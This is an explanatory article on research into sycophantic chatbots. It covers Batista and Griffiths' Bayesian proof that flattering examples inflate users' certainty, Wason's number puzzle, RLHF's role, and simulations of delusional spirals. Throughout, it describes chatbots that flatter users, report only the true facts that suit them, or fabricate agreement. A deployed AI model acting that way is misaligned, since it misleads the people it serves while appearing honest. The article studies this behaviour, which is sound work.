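# The Princeton study of sycophantic AI and false certainty

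## The study and the ideas it builds on

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, is about how people's beliefs change when a chatbot keeps agreeing with them. Both belong to Princeton University's psychology department, and Batista also works in the School of Public and International Affairs and Griffiths in computer science. They argue mathematically that a perfectly rational person who receives examples fitting what they already think will grow surer of it without getting closer to the truth. They then looked for the same pattern in 557 people who played a number puzzle with a chatbot, and found that players with an ordinary chatbot seldom discovered the rule but still became more confident.

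The "rational analysis" of the title is a method from cognitive science. The researcher works out what an ideal reasoner would conclude from certain information and uses the answer as a benchmark for real people. In this study, the method also helps identify the cause of errors, because if even the ideal reasoner goes wrong, the problem is in the information rather than the reasoner's biases.

Batista and Griffiths posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 15 February 2026. Princeton University (2026) lists it among the posters at CogSci 2026, the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting, held in Rio de Janeiro from 22 to 25 July.

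The paper reached a wider public in March 2026 through a newsletter post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, Marcus wrote that the study had "profound" implications for education, scientific discovery and mental health, and perhaps for politics and war. He took the headline from the paper's abstract, and he also quotes Batista and Griffiths' phrase "delusion-like epistemic states". The description of sycophantic AI as a "personal echo chamber" that can "keep you from finding good ideas" is his own. He closes by advising people who want to find truth to "Go elsewhere", which Batista and Griffiths do not recommend.

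Marcus also writes that essentially anyone who uses a chatbot is at risk. The mathematics gives this some support, since it applies to any user, however careful, who assumes the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world. The experimental support is much narrower. Batista and Griffiths point out that their puzzle was abstract, with little at stake, and that it did not leave players "unhinged from reality", because the numbers on the screen did fit the rule. They add that in creative work, a chatbot is often right to go along with the user's idea.

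### Sycophancy and hallucination

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. Batista and Griffiths give the example of a user who asks whether movies are getting longer or it just seems that way. The chatbot will probably say they are getting longer, but if the user asks whether they are getting shorter, it will probably agree with that too.

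The words "at the expense of" matter because a chatbot is right to agree with a correct statement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) base their whole measurement on this point in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from the technology company Meta. They first judge whether the user's claim holds up, and count agreement as a fault only if the user needed correcting or at least a caveat.

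A hallucination, by contrast, is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. Suppose a commuter suspects that her bus is nearly always late, and asks a friend who rides it every day. Making up late arrivals would be the human counterpart of hallucination. Mentioning only the days when the bus really was late, because that is what she seems to want to hear, would be sycophancy as Batista and Griffiths model it. The commuter could catch the made-up arrivals by checking them against the bus company's records, but that check wouldn't expose the sycophancy, because each report would be true and only the other days would be missing.

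Real chatbots can be sycophantic and say something false at the same time. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues showed five chatbots of the time famous poems with the wrong poet's name. The chatbots could name the right author when asked directly, yet they frequently discussed the poem as the work of the poet the user had mentioned. Batista and Griffiths leave such cases out of their argument and consider only the selection of true information. They set a stricter test by asking whether a chatbot can mislead someone without saying anything untrue.

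### Why training on approval rewards agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which developers use to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. People read two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, the preference model, which scores any reply by how much people would like it. They then adjust the chatbot, over many rounds, toward replies that score well. If raters tend to like replies that agree with them, those replies will score higher and the chatbot will learn to agree, even if nobody told the raters to reward agreement.

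Sharma and colleagues tested whether human raters prefer replies that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or less assertive. A statistical model then used those features to predict which reply the rater had chosen, and was right for 71.3 percent of the pairs it had not seen before. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percent, and raters also favored truthful replies. The researchers also selected replies using scores from a preference model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time. As they selected more strongly for high scores, some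 forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

That work is now three years old, and later evidence is more mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed the same Anthropic dataset and two others, measuring how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. In all three datasets the most common result was a tie, and the margin was often widest where the user was right.

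The averages combine sharply different results, though. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. Whether people like flattery depends on which people they are and what the researchers asked them to judge.

Even a weak preference for agreement in the ratings can make a chatbot strongly sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation in which training toward high scores makes the chatbot more sycophantic if agreeing replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Some sycophancy may also predate feedback training. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one early study found it in models that had not yet gone through that training, but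 the finding did not hold up on OpenAI's raw models. Approval training therefore probably contributes to sycophancy, but how much is uncertain. Batista and Griffiths cite it as one possible cause, though their argument assumes only that a chatbot offers agreeable examples, whatever the reason.

### Wason's number puzzle

To test the argument on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle from the psychologist Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason gave it to 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time. He showed each student the numbers 2-4-6 and said that they obeyed a simple rule, which the student had to find. The student wrote down three more numbers and a reason for choosing them, and Wason said whether they obeyed the rule. Students could try as many triples as they liked, but each was supposed to announce a rule only when highly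 confident. If the rule was wrong, Wason said so and the student kept trying, for up to 45 minutes.

The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", which is so broad that most people do not think of it. A 19-year-old first-year student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, and was told that each fit the rule. She announced that the rule was to add two to get the next number, which was wrong. She then tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99, which also fit, and wrongly announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. She made two more wrong announcements, both versions of "add the same amount each time", before she tried 1-4-9 and got the answer, after 17 minutes.

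Her first four tests could not have shown her that her guess was wrong. Any three numbers that increase by two also fit the real rule, which is only that the numbers go up, so a player who believes "increasing by two" and tries only such triples will always hear yes. A no is not much use either, because a triple like 6-4-2 breaks both the real rule and "increasing by two", so it doesn't rule out the wrong guess. A player needs a triple that breaks their own guess and still gets a yes.

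Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement, and ten more at their second. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on a version of the puzzle, puts the final number of successful students at 21. The six who were right the first time had tried eight triples on average before announcing a rule, and most of those triples went against a reason they had already given. The 22 who were wrong the first time had tried fewer than four, nearly all of them in line with their reasons.

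Wason considered whether some students failed because they knew number-series questions from intelligence tests and assumed that only one rule could fit 2-4-6. But 15 of the 21 who succeeded did so only after the experimenter had told them they were wrong, and Wason remarked that real life has no authority to do this. Someone testing a pet theory on an agreeable chatbot also has no authority to tell them when they are wrong.

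### When looking for a yes makes sense

Psychologists came to treat Wason's puzzle as a standard demonstration of "confirmation bias", the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that this label confused avoiding contrary evidence with using a positive test strategy. Most players, they thought, were doing the latter, testing a guess on cases that fit it rather than cases that didn't. Such a test can still show that the guess is wrong. For example, an astronomer who thinks that a certain kind of star has planets will point a telescope at stars of that kind, and may well find no planets.

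Klayman and Ha cite an experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues that fits this reading, since its players were willing to learn that they were wrong. Tweney's team kept Wason's rule but replaced the answers "yes" and "no" with "DAX" for increasing triples and "MED" for all others. Players made even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the puzzle far more often, because they now had two rules to find and looked for positive examples of each.

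The positive test strategy is usually better for anything rare. Suppose one person in a hundred has a certain disease, and a researcher also picks out one person in a hundred as at risk. The researcher then wrongly includes as many people as they wrongly leave out. But the people wrongly included are all within the 1 percent the researcher picked, while those wrongly left out are scattered through the other 99 percent. By Klayman and Ha's formula, checking someone in the picked group is therefore 99 times as likely to expose a mistake as checking someone outside it.

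The strategy fails when the true rule covers everything the guess covers and more. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product, when any visual advertising would work. Each new television commercial succeeds, so the manufacturer never learns that magazine advertisements would work too. Wason had designed his puzzle so that people's likely first guesses would be too narrow in the same way.

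Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even". Klayman and Ha had already discussed this rule and noted that a positive test can expose the mistake here. A player who believes "increasing by two" might propose 1-3-5, which fits the guess, and learn that it breaks the rule. But in Batista and Griffiths's version the chatbot chooses the triples, and if it shows only those that fit both the player's guess and the hidden rule, it will never show 1-3-5. As can happen in Wason's task, the player then sees no evidence that the guess is wrong.

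### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The mathematical argument concerns a Bayesian agent, an idealized reasoner who revises the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the new evidence. Suppose the commuter considers only two hypotheses: her bus is late on 80 percent of days, or it is late on 40 percent. Before she has any evidence, she thinks they are equally likely, so each has a prior probability of 50 percent.

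On Monday the bus is late. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gave to what actually happened, here 0.8 for the first hypothesis and 0.4 for the second. To update, she multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.4 and 0.2, and then rescales the two numbers so that they add up to one. The results are the posterior probabilities: 67 percent for "usually late" and 33 percent for the alternative. In symbols, with h for a hypothesis and d for the data,

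p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

where p(h) is the prior, p(d | h) the likelihood and p(h | d) the posterior. The term p(d) does the rescaling; it is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses. Monday's posterior becomes Tuesday's prior, and the process repeats. A second late bus would take her to 80 percent. If the bus had been on time on Monday, she would have dropped from 50 percent to 25.

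Over many days, this procedure leads to the right answer if the evidence comes from the process that actually determines whether the bus is late, which Batista and Griffiths call the true process. Suppose the bus is late on 40 percent of days, and over ten days it is late four times and on time six. A commuter who sees all ten days ends up giving "usually late" a probability of about 2 percent.

Suppose she stays at home instead and relies on the friend who mentions only the late days. She hears four true reports, treats them as if they described four ordinary days, and does the same arithmetic correctly. She ends up 94 percent sure that the bus is usually late.

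## The mathematical argument: certainty without learning

Batista and Griffiths turn the commuter's mistake into a general result by making the source's examples depend on what the user has just said. Their agent starts with some initial evidence, d0, and calculates a posterior probability for each hypothesis, p(h | d0). She then tells a chatbot one hypothesis, h*, hoping to get more evidence. She draws h* at random from her posterior, so if she gives a hypothesis a probability of 60 percent, she names it 60 percent of the time.

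Suppose she wonders whether movies are getting longer, and considers only two answers. If A is true, 80 percent of new movies run longer than the ones she grew up with, and if B is true, 20 percent do. She gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, but B is true. Call a longer movie a "1" and a shorter one a "0". Updating as the commuter did, she raises her belief in A to 0.857 if she hears of a "1" and lowers it to 0.273 if she hears of a "0".

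Odds make longer conversations easier to follow. She starts at 1.5 to 1 in favor of A. A "1" is four times as probable under A as under B, so each "1" multiplies her odds by four and each "0" divides them by four.

### When the examples come from the world

An unbiased chatbot disregards h* and takes its example from the true process. The agent then updates in the usual way, and after n examples she has multiplied her starting belief by n likelihoods:

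p(h | d0, …, dn) ∝ p(h | d0) × p(d1 | h) × … × p(dn | h)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and leaves out the rescaling. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(h | d0) + log p(d1 | h) + … + log p(dn | h)

The first term is her starting belief, which stays fixed as she sees more examples. The rest is a sum that gains a term with each example. Over many examples, this sum comes close to n times the average of log p(d | h) over the examples the world actually produces. The negative of that average is the cross-entropy between the true process and h, which measures how badly h predicts what happens. The gap between the sums for a good predictor and a bad one grows with the number of examples, so the probability of the hypothesis with the lowest cross-entropy goes to 1 and the probabilities of the others go to 0. If one hypothesis matches the true process exactly, it has the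 lowest cross-entropy.

In the movie example, the world produces a "1" one time in five. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 0.50 for B and 1.33 for A, so the agent's belief converges quickly on B. Five examples at the average rate (one "1" and four "0"s) move her odds from 1.5 to 1 in favor of A to about 43 to 1 in favor of B, which makes her about 98 percent sure of the truth.

### When the examples come from the user's guess

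The sycophantic chatbot draws its example from p(d | h*), the distribution that would hold if the user's guess were right. If she says A, four in five of the movies it mentions will be longer ones. These can all be real, since there are plenty of long movies even if B is true, but the algebra would be the same if the chatbot made them up. The user doesn't know this and updates exactly as before.

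To find the effect, Batista and Griffiths average her new belief in a hypothesis h over everything that could happen in the exchange, meaning every guess she might state and every example she might get back. With Σ for "add up over", the average is

Σ(d1) Σ(h*) [ p(d1 | h) × p(h | d0) / p(d1 | d0) ] × p(d1 | h*) × p(h* | d0)

The term in square brackets is her new belief after seeing d1, given by Bayes' rule. The two factors after the brackets give the probability that she states h* and then receives d1. The denominator p(d1 | d0), again the sum of prior times likelihood, is also the probability she gave d1 before seeing it.

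Nothing in the bracket depends on h*, because she updates in the same way whichever guess prompted the example. The bracket can therefore move outside the sum over h*:

Σ(d1) [ p(d1 | h) × p(h | d0) / p(d1 | d0) ] × Σ(h*) p(d1 | h*) × p(h* | d0)

The sum on the right adds up the likelihood times the belief over all hypotheses. But that is just how she arrived at the denominator, so the two cancel:

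Σ(d1) p(d1 | h) × p(h | d0) = p(h | d0)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to one. On average, her belief after the exchange is exactly what it was before.

The cancellation means that a source that draws on her own guesses gives her each kind of example exactly as often as she expects it, so on average she learns nothing from it. In the movie example, she expects a "1" with probability 0.56. Among many users who start with the same beliefs, the sycophantic chatbot gives a "1" to 56 percent, while the unbiased chatbot gives one to only 20 percent. The table shows belief in A after a single example.

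| What the user said | Share of users | Average belief in A, sycophantic source | Average belief in A, unbiased source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| B | 40% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.60 | 0.39 |

The users who said B do as well with the flattering source as with the honest one, because their guess happened to match the true distribution. Their lucky guesses exactly offset the harm to the users who said A.

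### Why each person grows surer while the average stands still

Users' beliefs can change a lot while their average stays the same. After one sycophantic example, 56 percent of users have been told of a "1" and give A a probability of 0.857. The other 44 percent have been told of a "0" and give B a probability of 0.727. Users' average confidence in the answer they now favor has risen from 0.60 to 0.80, but their average belief in A is still 0.60.

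Suppose a user says A and keeps hearing examples drawn from A. At the average rate, five examples contain four "1"s and one "0", which raise her odds on A from 1.5:1 to 96:1. She is then about 99 percent sure of A, which is false. She becomes certain in the same way as with the unbiased source, except that the examples come from her guess instead of the true process. Because she based that guess on d0 alone, her added confidence reflects no new information about movies.

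Five examples are enough here only because A and B make such different predictions. If a "1" had a probability of 0.55 under A and 0.45 under B, she would need about 207 examples to become equally sure. The proof establishes which way her confidence moves but not how fast, and it does not estimate how strong the effect is in real people.

The two halves of the argument also assume slightly different procedures. In the averaging half, the user states a fresh guess each round, drawn from her updated beliefs. In the half about the individual, she gets repeated examples from one guess. Both procedures give any sequence of examples the same probability. For example, if she fixes her guess at the start, the chance of hearing about two longer movies in a row is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2, which is 0.40. If she guesses afresh each round, the chance of hearing about a longer movie first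 is 0.56. That raises her belief in A to 0.857, which makes the chance of a second longer movie 0.714, and 0.56 × 0.714 is also 0.40.

The general version is a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, explain it by comparing two ways of drawing a hypothesis from a prior. A statistician can draw one directly, or she can simulate an endless dataset one item at a time, drawing each item from her current predictions, and see which hypothesis the dataset identifies. Both methods yield any given hypothesis with the same probability, provided the data can tell the hypotheses apart. A user who restates her belief to a sycophantic chatbot is in effect using the second method. Her belief will settle on one hypothesis, and in the movie example it settles on A for 60 percent of users and on B for 40 percent.

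The procedures differ in whether the first guess decides the outcome. A user who sticks to A becomes certain of A. Among users who start with A but guess afresh each round, about 26 percent move to B, because an early run of "0"s can change their next guess. Batista and Griffiths' statement that beliefs concentrate on h* is therefore exact for a user who sticks to her first guess. A user who guesses afresh becomes just as certain, but not necessarily of her first guess.

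### Chains of learners

Griffiths had used the same cancellation nearly twenty years earlier to study how languages change. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) imagine a chain of people. The first hears some utterances, infers a language from them and speaks it to the second, who does the same for the third. All are Bayesian agents with the same prior, and each draws a language at random from her posterior. As the chain grows, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard.

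The movie numbers can also describe a chain of learners with two languages, A and B, in which each learner hears one utterance from the previous learner. A learner speaks A with probability 0.74 after an A speaker and 0.39 after a B speaker. If the first learner speaks B, the probability of A is 0.39 for the second learner, 0.53 for the third, 0.57 for the fourth and 0.59 for the fifth, approaching the prior of 0.60. Griffiths and Kalish explain that every learner applies the prior again, but the data at the start of the chain count only once.

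False certainty does not develop in this chain because each learner begins from the prior and hears only her predecessor, so the language keeps switching between A and B. The chatbot's user gets stuck because she remembers every example and adds it to the earlier ones. Neither process takes in information from the outside world, but conviction builds only when the learner remembers earlier examples.

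Griffiths and Kalish also consider learners who always choose the most probable language. The outcome then depends on the amount of data as well as the prior, instead of simply matching the prior. Something similar happens with the chatbot. If all users in the movie example state their best guess, they all say A in the first round, and average belief in A rises to 0.74. In the long run, 80 percent of them become certain of A. Average belief no longer stays constant but moves away from the truth, although it would have moved toward the truth if A had been true. Batista and Griffiths' exact result therefore requires users who sometimes state their second choice. Griffiths and Kalish defend this assumption for their learners by citing "probability matching", people's well-established habit of choosing options about as often as they seem likely to be right.

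### What the result depends on

An unbiased source leads the agent to the truth only if the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose that 40 percent of new movies are longer. Neither A nor B is right, but B has the lower cross-entropy (0.78 against 1.05), so the agent will become certain of B from unbiased evidence. False certainty can therefore arise without sycophancy. The result for the sycophantic source holds whether or not the truth is among the hypotheses, because the true process does not appear in its equations. The users' average belief would stay at 0.60 whatever the true share of longer movies.

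For average belief to stay exactly the same, the chatbot must also sample faithfully from the user's guess, including examples that count against it. A user who says A will still hear about a shorter movie one time in five. The commuter's friend, who never mentioned a bus that came on time, did not sample this way. If the chatbot gave only "1"s to users who said A and only "0"s to users who said B, average belief in A would rise from 0.60 to 0.62 after one round, so the group would drift toward the view it already favored.

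Users can still reach the truth if a chatbot draws enough of its examples from the world instead of from their guess. In the movie example, users who stick to A will still become certain of it as long as more than half of the examples come from their guess. With fewer than half, the examples from the world eventually outweigh the others. Much therefore depends on how real chatbots choose what to mention. Batista and Griffiths assume sampling from the guess and do not derive it from the workings of any language model, so only observation can show whether a given chatbot behaves like that.

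The most important assumption is that the user treats the examples as independent evidence. If she knew that the chatbot drew them from her own guess, she would see that a "1" was equally likely whether A or B was true. The likelihoods would then cancel, and her belief in A would stay at 0.6.

Someone who knows how a source selects what to report can sometimes correct for the selection instead of ignoring the source. If the commuter knew that her friend mentioned every late bus but only one on-time bus in three, she could count each on-time report three times and recover the true rate. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao, 2026) proves that Bayesian agents who see only a selected part of the evidence can eventually learn the truth from it under some ways of selecting. But weighting cannot help if the friend never mentions on-time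 buses. It also requires knowing how a particular chatbot selects, which is much more than knowing that chatbots flatter in general. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), even ideal users who suspect flattery remain vulnerable.

### Whether people allow for selection

Batista and Griffiths' agent reasons perfectly except that she is wrong about where her examples come from. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people draw the same kind of mistaken conclusion even when they know where their examples come from. A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and said whether the average was above or below 100. The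 computer then showed more of the six, chosen to favor the participant's answer. If the participant had said "above", it showed every remaining number over 100, adding lower ones only if needed to make up three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

In one task the first number was 150, and a participant who said "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so a careful participant would count each as 70 and get an average of 110. Someone who forgot about them would average the four visible numbers and get 130. The mean answer was 119.4. A control group that saw the same four numbers, plus two 70s in place of the missing ones, gave a mean answer of 109.8.

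Enke placed every answer on a scale from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for ignoring the missing numbers entirely. The selected examples moved people up this scale by 0.4 to 0.6 compared with the control group. Few people consistently made the partial correction that this shift suggests. Of the participants who followed a stable method, 87 percent either corrected exactly or did not correct at all. If chatbot users are similar, Batista and Griffiths' argument may describe some of them very well and others hardly at all.

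The people who failed to correct for the missing numbers seem not to have thought of them. They made the same error when the computer hid numbers at random, which introduced no bias and required them only to remember that some numbers were missing. Seeing the right answers to six earlier tasks did not help, but an on-screen reminder of the numbers they could not see cut the error by about half. Enke's participants had an easier job than users of an agreeable chatbot, who get no such reminder and have not passed a quiz on how it picks its examples. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong selection neglect in an investment game where players learned from the outcomes of others.

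Research on how people generalize from examples gives a more favorable picture. Psychologists distinguish "strong sampling", in which someone picks examples from inside a category to show what belongs to it, from "weak sampling", in which examples turn up without regard to the category. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes an experiment by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum in which learners saw the same examples of a new word, chosen either by someone who knew its meaning or by someone who did not. The learners tended to generalize differently in the two cases. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* reports that adults treat the absence of a sentence as evidence that it is ungrammatical only when how the sentences were produced justifies this.

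The distinction matters for the proof because the agent in effect assumes strong sampling when it updates. Consider the number puzzle with even numbers up to 20. A thousand triples fit the rule "all three numbers must be even", and only eight fit "even numbers increasing by two". If a player thinks the chatbot picks at random from the triples that fit the rule, she should treat 8-10-12 as strong evidence for the narrow rule, because the triple is 125 times as likely under that rule (one in eight) as under the broad one (one in a thousand). If she thinks 8-10-12 is an arbitrary triple that happens to fit, it supports both rules equally and gives her no new reason to favor the narrow one. She can still grow more confident if the triple rules out some third possibility, but the steep rise in confidence in the proof comes from trusting that the examples represent the rule.

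*The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* reports that people's beliefs about how examples were chosen affect what they infer from them. Participants judged how far a property of a few examples extends to other cases. When the examples were similar, participants who believed someone had picked them on purpose drew narrower conclusions than those who believed they were chosen at random. A chatbot that offers one similar triple after another should therefore mislead a user most if she thinks it is choosing them to be helpful.

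Listeners can also allow for a speaker's agenda. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) adds "rhetorical sampling" to the list, in which the speaker selects evidence to persuade. A listener who assumes this will take a weak argument as a sign that the speaker had nothing better. However, people can hardly make that allowance for a chatbot unless they realize it has a reason to select evidence. The experiments suggest that people adjust when how the evidence was selected is obvious and easy to use, but that many stop adjusting when they have to work out what is missing.

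Chatbot users also do part of the selecting through how they word their questions. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants on how people look things up. When people wrote a search term on a topic such as caffeine or nuclear energy, its slant tended to match what they already believed. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24 for six assigned topics, and at most about a third of the terms on any topic leaned either way. When participants picked a food or drink they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, yet only 8 percent said they had worded the search to confirm their view. As far as people can report their own motives, this agrees with Batista and Griffiths' claim that the mechanism doesn't require a wish to be proved right. The weak correlations also show that ordinary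 searching is very different from using a source that samples purely from the user's guess.

The slant of a query nonetheless affected what people believed. In one set of studies, Leung and Urminsky assigned search terms at random, so some participants googled "nuclear energy is good" and others "nuclear energy is bad". Their opinions afterwards differed in the direction of the search term on all six topics. The researchers repeated this with answers from ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Opinions on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers also mentioned the opposing view.

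Participants did little to correct for this on their own. A second search did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs, though that study had only 130 participants. In another study, some participants had to consider, before searching, how the opposite search term might change their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap between those who looked up the benefits of caffeine and those who looked up its risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

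Changing the source worked without any effort from the user. In the last study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer to the question as worded, and the other gave a balanced answer with several perspectives. People who got the balanced answer had a more positive view of aging afterward (3.98 against 3.40), and they rated their answer no less useful or relevant than the other group did.

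## Simulated conversations between a rational user and a flattering chatbot

In Batista and Griffiths' proof, the chatbot flatters in every reply and the user never suspects it. A week after they posted it, Chandra and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Washington, posted a model in which the chatbot may flatter only some of the time and the user may suspect it. They simulated conversations with the model and counted how often the user, an ideal reasoner, became sure of something false.

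### One round of conversation

The conversation concerns one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In every simulation "safe" is the true answer. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random from her current belief, as in the Princeton proof.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts, such as headlines in that day's news. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
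3. The chatbot chooses a reply. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever would most raise her belief in the opinion she just stated, true or not.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Suppose the user says she has doubts about the flu shot. One headline reports that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other reports that a child had a severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either. A sycophantic one mentions the allergic reaction, or falsely claims that the study found a link.

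The sycophancy rate, written π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement of 50 to 70 percent for leading chatbots, but treat it only as a rough guide. Those chatbots are also now out of date.

The researchers call a delusional spiral "catastrophic" if the user reaches 99 percent confidence in the false answer at any point in the conversation. The threshold represents the confidence at which someone might act on the belief, for example by canceling a vaccination. Each user starts out considering the two answers equally likely and talks for 100 rounds. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They chose these settings somewhat arbitrarily, and say that other choices change the overall rates but not the pattern.

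### A user who suspects nothing

The "naive" user takes every reply to be impartial, so each one multiplies her odds in favor of the answer it supports by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). To become 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she needs twelve more replies supporting that claim than opposing it.

Users seldom become certain of a falsehood when the chatbot is impartial, because three in five of its replies point to the truth. Slightly under 1 percent still do, through bad luck alone.

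At π = 1, the chatbot always backs what the user says, so nothing it tells her depends on whether vaccines are safe. She starts undecided and the chatbot treats both answers alike, so half of all users become certain of the truth and half become certain of the falsehood, which brings the rate to 0.5. Chandra and colleagues write that the first opinion she states decides which belief she ends up with. But she draws a new opinion each round, and about one user in four ends up certain of the opposite of what she first said.

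The rate climbs steeply between these extremes because a false belief can sustain itself. A user who is almost sure that vaccines are dangerous says so nearly every time, and every sycophantic reply then supports her. Only impartial replies can change her mind, and two in five of those also support the false belief. Once more than one reply in six is sycophantic, most replies support it.

To separate the effects of flattery and fabrication, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that makes up replies at random, whatever the user thinks. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every value of π above zero. When every reply was made up at random, about 23 percent of naive users reached false certainty within 100 rounds, compared with 50 percent when every reply was flattering.

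### A chatbot that tells only the truth

Chandra and colleagues also tested whether stopping the chatbot from making things up would prevent the spirals. They simulated a "factual" sycophant, which must report one of its two facts correctly but picks the one that suits the user better. It represents a chatbot that looks up and cites real sources but whose training still rewards approval. Spirals still occurred, although all 100 statements the user heard over 100 rounds were true. They were rarer than before, but their rate increased with π and was significantly above the impartial level even at π = 0.1.

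The chatbot can mislead with true facts because it chooses which of two to report. A fact picked at random supports the false answer, "dangerous," 40 percent of the time, but at least one of two facts supports it 64 percent of the time. A user convinced of that answer will therefore get a true fact supporting it in 64 percent of sycophantic replies. She treats each fact as if it were picked at random, the same mistake the commuter made when she trusted her friend's reports of late buses.

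The researchers show most of their rates only in a graph, but the rates can be calculated from the settings because each reply moves the naive user's odds one step up or down. The table gives the approximate share of naive users who reach 99 percent confidence in the false answer.

| Sycophancy rate π | Fabricating chatbot | Factual chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 6% |
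| 1 | 50% | 15% |

In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) independently reran the simulation with 50 rounds instead of 100. A fabricating chatbot with π = 0.8 deluded 44.5 percent of naive users, close to the 44 percent that this calculation gives.

The factual chatbot looks much safer in the table largely because it has only two facts to choose from, a number the researchers picked for convenience. With ten facts, at least one would support the false answer 99 percent of the time, and the factual chatbot would do almost as much harm as the fabricating one. A real chatbot can find far more than two relevant facts on most disputed questions.

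### A user who suspects flattery

The "informed" user knows how the chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it flatters. She first treats every value of π as equally likely, then revises her beliefs about the chatbot and about vaccines together after each reply.

Her suspicion changes how far a reply shifts her belief. Suppose she thinks that half the replies come from a fabricating flatterer. If she says "dangerous" and the chatbot agrees, that reply has a probability of 0.8 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.7 if they are safe, so it shifts her odds by only 8 to 7. If the chatbot contradicts her, her odds shift by the full 3 to 2, because a flatterer would have agreed.

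This protects her very well. The graph of results for naive users runs to 60 percent, while the one for informed users stops at 1.5 percent, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*. Within that small range, a fabricating chatbot is most dangerous at middling rates of flattery. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and they declined from 0.6 upward. When a chatbot flatters constantly, the user detects it and learns almost nothing from its replies, so her belief stays near 50 percent. At middling rates, the replies still contain real information, so she is right to give them some weight, but a run of flattery can occasionally lead her to the wrong answer.

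Oddly, combining the two remedies worked less well than informing users alone. Informed users were more likely to spiral with a factual chatbot than with a fabricating one, and their risk kept rising with π, significantly so from 0.2. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect when it consists of selected truths. The simulation's settings support this. A fabricating chatbot that always flatters never contradicts the user, which soon looks suspicious. A factual one has to contradict her whenever both facts point the other way, which happens 36 percent of the time when she says "dangerous" and 16 percent when she says "safe". It therefore looks more like an honest source. It also contradicts her more often when she is wrong than when she is right, which makes it more informative than the fabricator and gives her good reason to keep listening.

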